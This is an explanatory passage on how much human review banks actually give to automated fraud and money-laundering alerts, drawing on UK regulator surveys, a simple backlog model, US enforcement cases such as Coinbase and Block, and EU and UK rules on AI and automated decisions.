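The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey the Bank ran with the FCA, which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. The survey covered 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, and a third of the respondents used AI to detect fraud. Across all purposes, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

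The report adds that "24% of those" were semi-autonomous, meaning the system makes some decisions itself but is designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Taken literally, this is 24% of 55%, or about 13% of all AI uses. However, the chart of the same data is labelled "Percentage of firms", so the denominator is uncertain.

A fraud detector with a review band would count as semi-autonomous even if people reviewed only a few of its cases. The survey counts each use once, so a model that scores millions of payments counts the same as a tool that sorts office email. The figures therefore don't show what share of decisions people review.

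Among firms using AI or planning to, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used and 34% said they understood it completely. The Bank of England attributes the incomplete understanding largely to models bought from other companies. Explanation software was already common, and 64% of firms reported using Shapley values, the basis of SHAP.

The two regulators' new survey, published in October 2026, had 196 respondents, of whom 105 answered the full set of questions. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that comparisons with 2024 need care because the respondents and the questions changed. Much of the new detail is about AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as make predictions. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions, and 2% had agents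 with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments.

These answers show that firms are cautious about letting agents move money, but they provide little information about ordinary fraud models, which have approved and declined payments automatically for years.

Almost all full respondents (94%) had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Other companies supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material. Legal 500 reports that 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract for these third-party systems. An analyst who doubts a score from such a system may find that nobody in the bank can explain it.

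### When alerts arrive faster than staff can close them

Suppose a bank's software raises 1,200 alerts a day and its staff close 1,000. If $\lambda$ is the number of alerts raised each day and $\mu$ the number closed, the backlog after $t$ days and the wait for a new alert are

$$B(t) = (\lambda - \mu)\,t, \qquad W(t) = \frac{B(t)}{\mu}$$

A backlog that grows by 200 alerts a day reaches 18,000 after 90 days. If staff review 1,000 alerts a day, oldest first, a new alert then waits 18 days before anyone opens it.

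Hiring enough people to close 1,200 alerts a day would stop the backlog from growing but leave its 18,000 alerts in place. A team that closed 1,300 a day would need another 180 days to clear them. To clear them in 30 days, the team would have to close 1,800 a day, nearly twice the bank's original capacity.

A bank can also make the backlog disappear without hiring anyone. The table assumes that a review takes 24 minutes at first.

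| What the bank does | Result after 90 days |
|---|---|
| Reviews the oldest alerts first | 18,000 alerts are waiting |
| Reviews the highest scores first and closes the rest each night | No backlog, but nobody has read 18,000 alerts |
| Raises the threshold until 1,000 alerts arrive a day | No backlog, but the software never raised 18,000 alerts |
| Cuts each review to 20 minutes | No backlog, but every review is a sixth shorter |

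Reviewing the highest scores first makes the most sense if the detector ranks cases well. But it gives little protection against evasion, because lowering a payment's score also moves the payment down the queue. A manager who watches only the size of the backlog would see no difference between the last three rows.

### Backlogs that regulators found

The best public evidence of review under pressure comes from enforcement against firms that fell behind on money-laundering alerts. Staff who find such an alert justified file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. In January 2023, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase settled with the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), agreeing to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance. By the end of 2021, Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old. It had hired outside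 contractors to clear the backlog, but the regulator found errors in many of their reviews, so a shrinking backlog is weak evidence that alerts were examined properly.

Block, the company behind the payment app Cash App, had a similar problem. NYDFS (2025) found that its customer checks and transaction monitoring were inadequate and that a backlog of alerts had built up between 2018 and 2021. The compliance site BankersOnline reports that the backlog grew from 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. If those counts were two years apart, new alerts exceeded closures by about 207 a day on average, almost the same gap as in the invented example.

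The regulator blamed the backlog partly on Block's failure to predict how Cash App's growth would affect the number of alerts. Block then failed to address the backlog for a significant period, according to FX News Group's *NY DFS announces $40M settlement with Block Inc*. The law firm Willkie (2025) reports that Block filed some suspicious activity reports more than a year after the original alert.

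Block paid New York $40 million and had to accept an independent monitor for 12 months. In a separate settlement, it paid 48 state regulators $80 million and agreed to have a consultant review its anti-money-laundering programme (CSBS, *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App*). These remedies let an outsider check whether the firm had enough staff and whether they did the work.

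A third regulator, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found in its *Consent Order* (2025) that Block had failed to provide effective customer service to Cash App's customers. Poor service can weaken a fraud detector, because a fraud that the customer can't report may enter the training data labelled as a genuine transaction.

Two older institutions avoided visible backlogs in ways similar to those in the table. In a 2018 settlement with US prosecutors, U.S. Bank admitted that for years it had capped the number of alerts based on its staffing. When its employees tested transactions just below the cut-off, they found that, on average, between 30% and 80% warranted a suspicious activity report. The bank then stopped the tests. TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in the US in 2024, had left some types of payment out of its automated monitoring, so 92% of its transaction volume went unmonitored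 between January 2018 and April 2024.

All these cases concern money laundering, where fixed rules often produce the alerts. For example, CryptoSlate's *Block Inc faces $40 million fine for lax Bitcoin transactions oversight* reports that Block's system raised an alert about a Bitcoin transfer only if the receiving wallet had more than 1% exposure to wallets linked to terrorism. The cases are therefore evidence about staffing and management, not about how well people review a learned model's scores.

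Any detector that raises alerts faster than staff can review them creates a backlog. A learned model may reduce the damage by ranking alerts more accurately, so that the ones staff don't reach are the least important. But its alerts can surge when customers' behaviour changes and the bank keeps the same threshold. Delay does more harm in fraud cases than in suspicious activity reporting. US firms generally have 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after they detect the relevant facts, whereas stolen money may leave the receiving account within minutes.

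### What the law requires of human review

New York comes closest to regulating capacity directly. Its transaction monitoring rule, Part 504, requires the banks and money transmitters it covers to fund their monitoring adequately, employ qualified people and write down how staff will investigate alerts, but it sets no ratio of staff to alerts.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to a list of high-risk systems. The list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A bank's fraud detector is therefore normally outside the high-risk rules. The exception appears in the credit-scoring entry, so it may not cover a fraud tool that falls under another entry, such as biometrics. Network intrusion detectors are also generally outside the list. Under the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation,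 components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

Without the exception, Article 14 would require the developer to design the detector so that people can oversee it effectively once the high-risk duties take effect. The people responsible would have to be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
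- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Even if fraud detectors were on the high-risk list, neither article would require a person to approve every payment, so a bank could continue to decide most payments automatically. The Act requires two people to confirm individual results only for certain remote biometric identification systems.

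Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The GDPR's recitals mention fraud monitoring as a purpose for which a law may authorise such decisions.

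It is debatable whether declining one card payment affects a customer significantly enough, since they can often pay another way. Freezing an account that holds a customer's wages is a much stronger case.

A bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee simply approve every automated decision. The EU's data protection authorities have advised since 2018 that human involvement must be more than token and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. One company produced the score and another used it, so the ruling doesn't settle how the law treats a bank's own fraud score, but it does make relying on a reviewer who nearly always follows the score risky.

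Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with looser rules. It allows most solely automated decisions as long as people can obtain human intervention and contest the result, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". A court might have to decide whether an analyst who spends ten seconds on each case meets that standard.

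Model-risk rules concern the detector as a whole. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued principles for managing model risk in 2023. They cover governance, model development and use, independent validation, a list of the bank's models ranked by risk, and steps to limit the harm when a model performs badly. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, which leaves out many smaller firms. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) says the principles don't depend on the technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. The Bank planned to build on them in 2026.

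For more than a decade, the main US guidance on banks' models was a document that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to question a model and influential enough to get it changed. It also called on banks to keep monitoring a model after approving it and to compare its predictions with real outcomes.

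Under either approach, a bank should notice if its detector starts to miss more fraud. But validators examine a model's overall performance, so a well-validated detector can still produce more alerts than the bank's investigators can read. Validators also can't count frauds that nobody reported.

Firms are often unsure how these general principles apply to AI. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) reports that firms want more practical guidance on model risk, explanations and accountability. The FCA responded in October 2026 with examples of good and poor practice but proposed no new rules.

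### How payment deadlines limit review

A legal duty to review a payment carefully is of little use if the money must move before anyone can read the case. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant euro transfers, which must reach the recipient within ten seconds. In the experiments, the online merchant's analysts took about a minute per purchase. Software therefore has to make the first decision on an instant payment. A person can review the payment afterwards, when the money may be gone, or deal with a customer whose payment the bank has refused.

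A British bank must normally get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day after receiving the order, and most transfers between individuals take seconds. Since October 2024, a bank has been able to hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. It can do this only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer has committed fraud and needs the time to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day after receiving the order, and it is liable for interest or charges that the delay causes the customer.

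A team with a backlog may struggle to meet these limits. In the earlier example, the backlog reaches 1,000 after five days, and the wait is then one day. From then on, staff who take the oldest cases first may open an alert too late to establish the grounds for a hold. After 20 days the wait is four days, about as long as a hold can last. A bank could avoid this by reviewing payments it can still stop before those already sent.

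Reimbursement rules increase the number of payments worth checking. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The main exceptions are customers who took part in the fraud and those who were grossly negligent, though the negligence exception doesn't apply to vulnerable customers. A bank generally has five business days to pay, but it can pause this period to gather information. Investigating these claims also takes staff time.

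To see the effect on the review threshold, suppose a customer wants to send £10,000 and wrongly holding the payment would cost the bank £20 in staff time and inconvenience. If the payment is a scam, the sending bank's half of the reimbursement is £5,000. By the same reasoning as in the merchant experiment, the bank should hold the payment if the chance of a scam is at least

$$\frac{20}{20 + 5{,}000} \approx 0.4\%$$

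This assumes that a hold always prevents the scam, which is optimistic because some customers insist on paying. At that threshold, the least suspicious payments on hold would include about 250 genuine ones for each scam. A bank that owed nothing to victims would have no direct financial reason to hold any of these payments. Reimbursement gives the bank a good reason to check more payments, but it doesn't provide more staff or extend the four-day hold. The receiving bank has a similar incentive to look for mule accounts, because it pays the other half of the reimbursement.

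### Whether human review should be compulsory

The case for compulsory review is strongest when a mistake would seriously harm a customer. A reviewer can phone the customer and learn something that isn't in the record, such as that a large payment to a stranger was for a car. A customer who can't pay the rent because their account is frozen also needs to reach an employee with the authority to unfreeze it. Review can protect the bank too, as when New York Fed staff stopped most of the Bangladesh Bank theft.

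The usual objection is that a bank can satisfy the requirement on paper with very little oversight. This happens when reviewers have a few seconds per case, can't see the relevant facts or expect trouble if they overrule the software. The errors of Coinbase's contractors show how it can happen under pressure. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA wants firms to maintain meaningful human oversight rather than treat it as a box-ticking exercise. The FCA had found that some firms introduced AI tools before deciding who could challenge them, which left staff with no clear way to escalate problems.

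Some regulated firms think that reviewing cases one by one is becoming unworkable, mainly for generative AI and agents, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*. A global survey summarised in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* concludes that "traditional manual oversight" is a poor fit for AI in finance, and that errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated. Firms that want to save on staff have an interest in this argument. The difficulty of detecting errors is also a reason to check more carefully, though perhaps by auditing samples and monitoring results instead of approving each case.

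Reviewers who rarely overrule the detector may still be checking its decisions. A bank could test whether they are by mixing past detector errors, unmarked, into the queue and counting how often reviewers correct them.

Compulsory review would also do little about evasion if it were modelled on the GDPR. The right to human intervention helps a customer whose payment the bank has blocked. A fraudster whose payment is approved automatically has no reason to ask for a review, and the victim may not yet know about the payment. To find these cases, a bank would have to check a random sample of approved payments, which a manager with 18,000 alerts waiting might find hard to justify.
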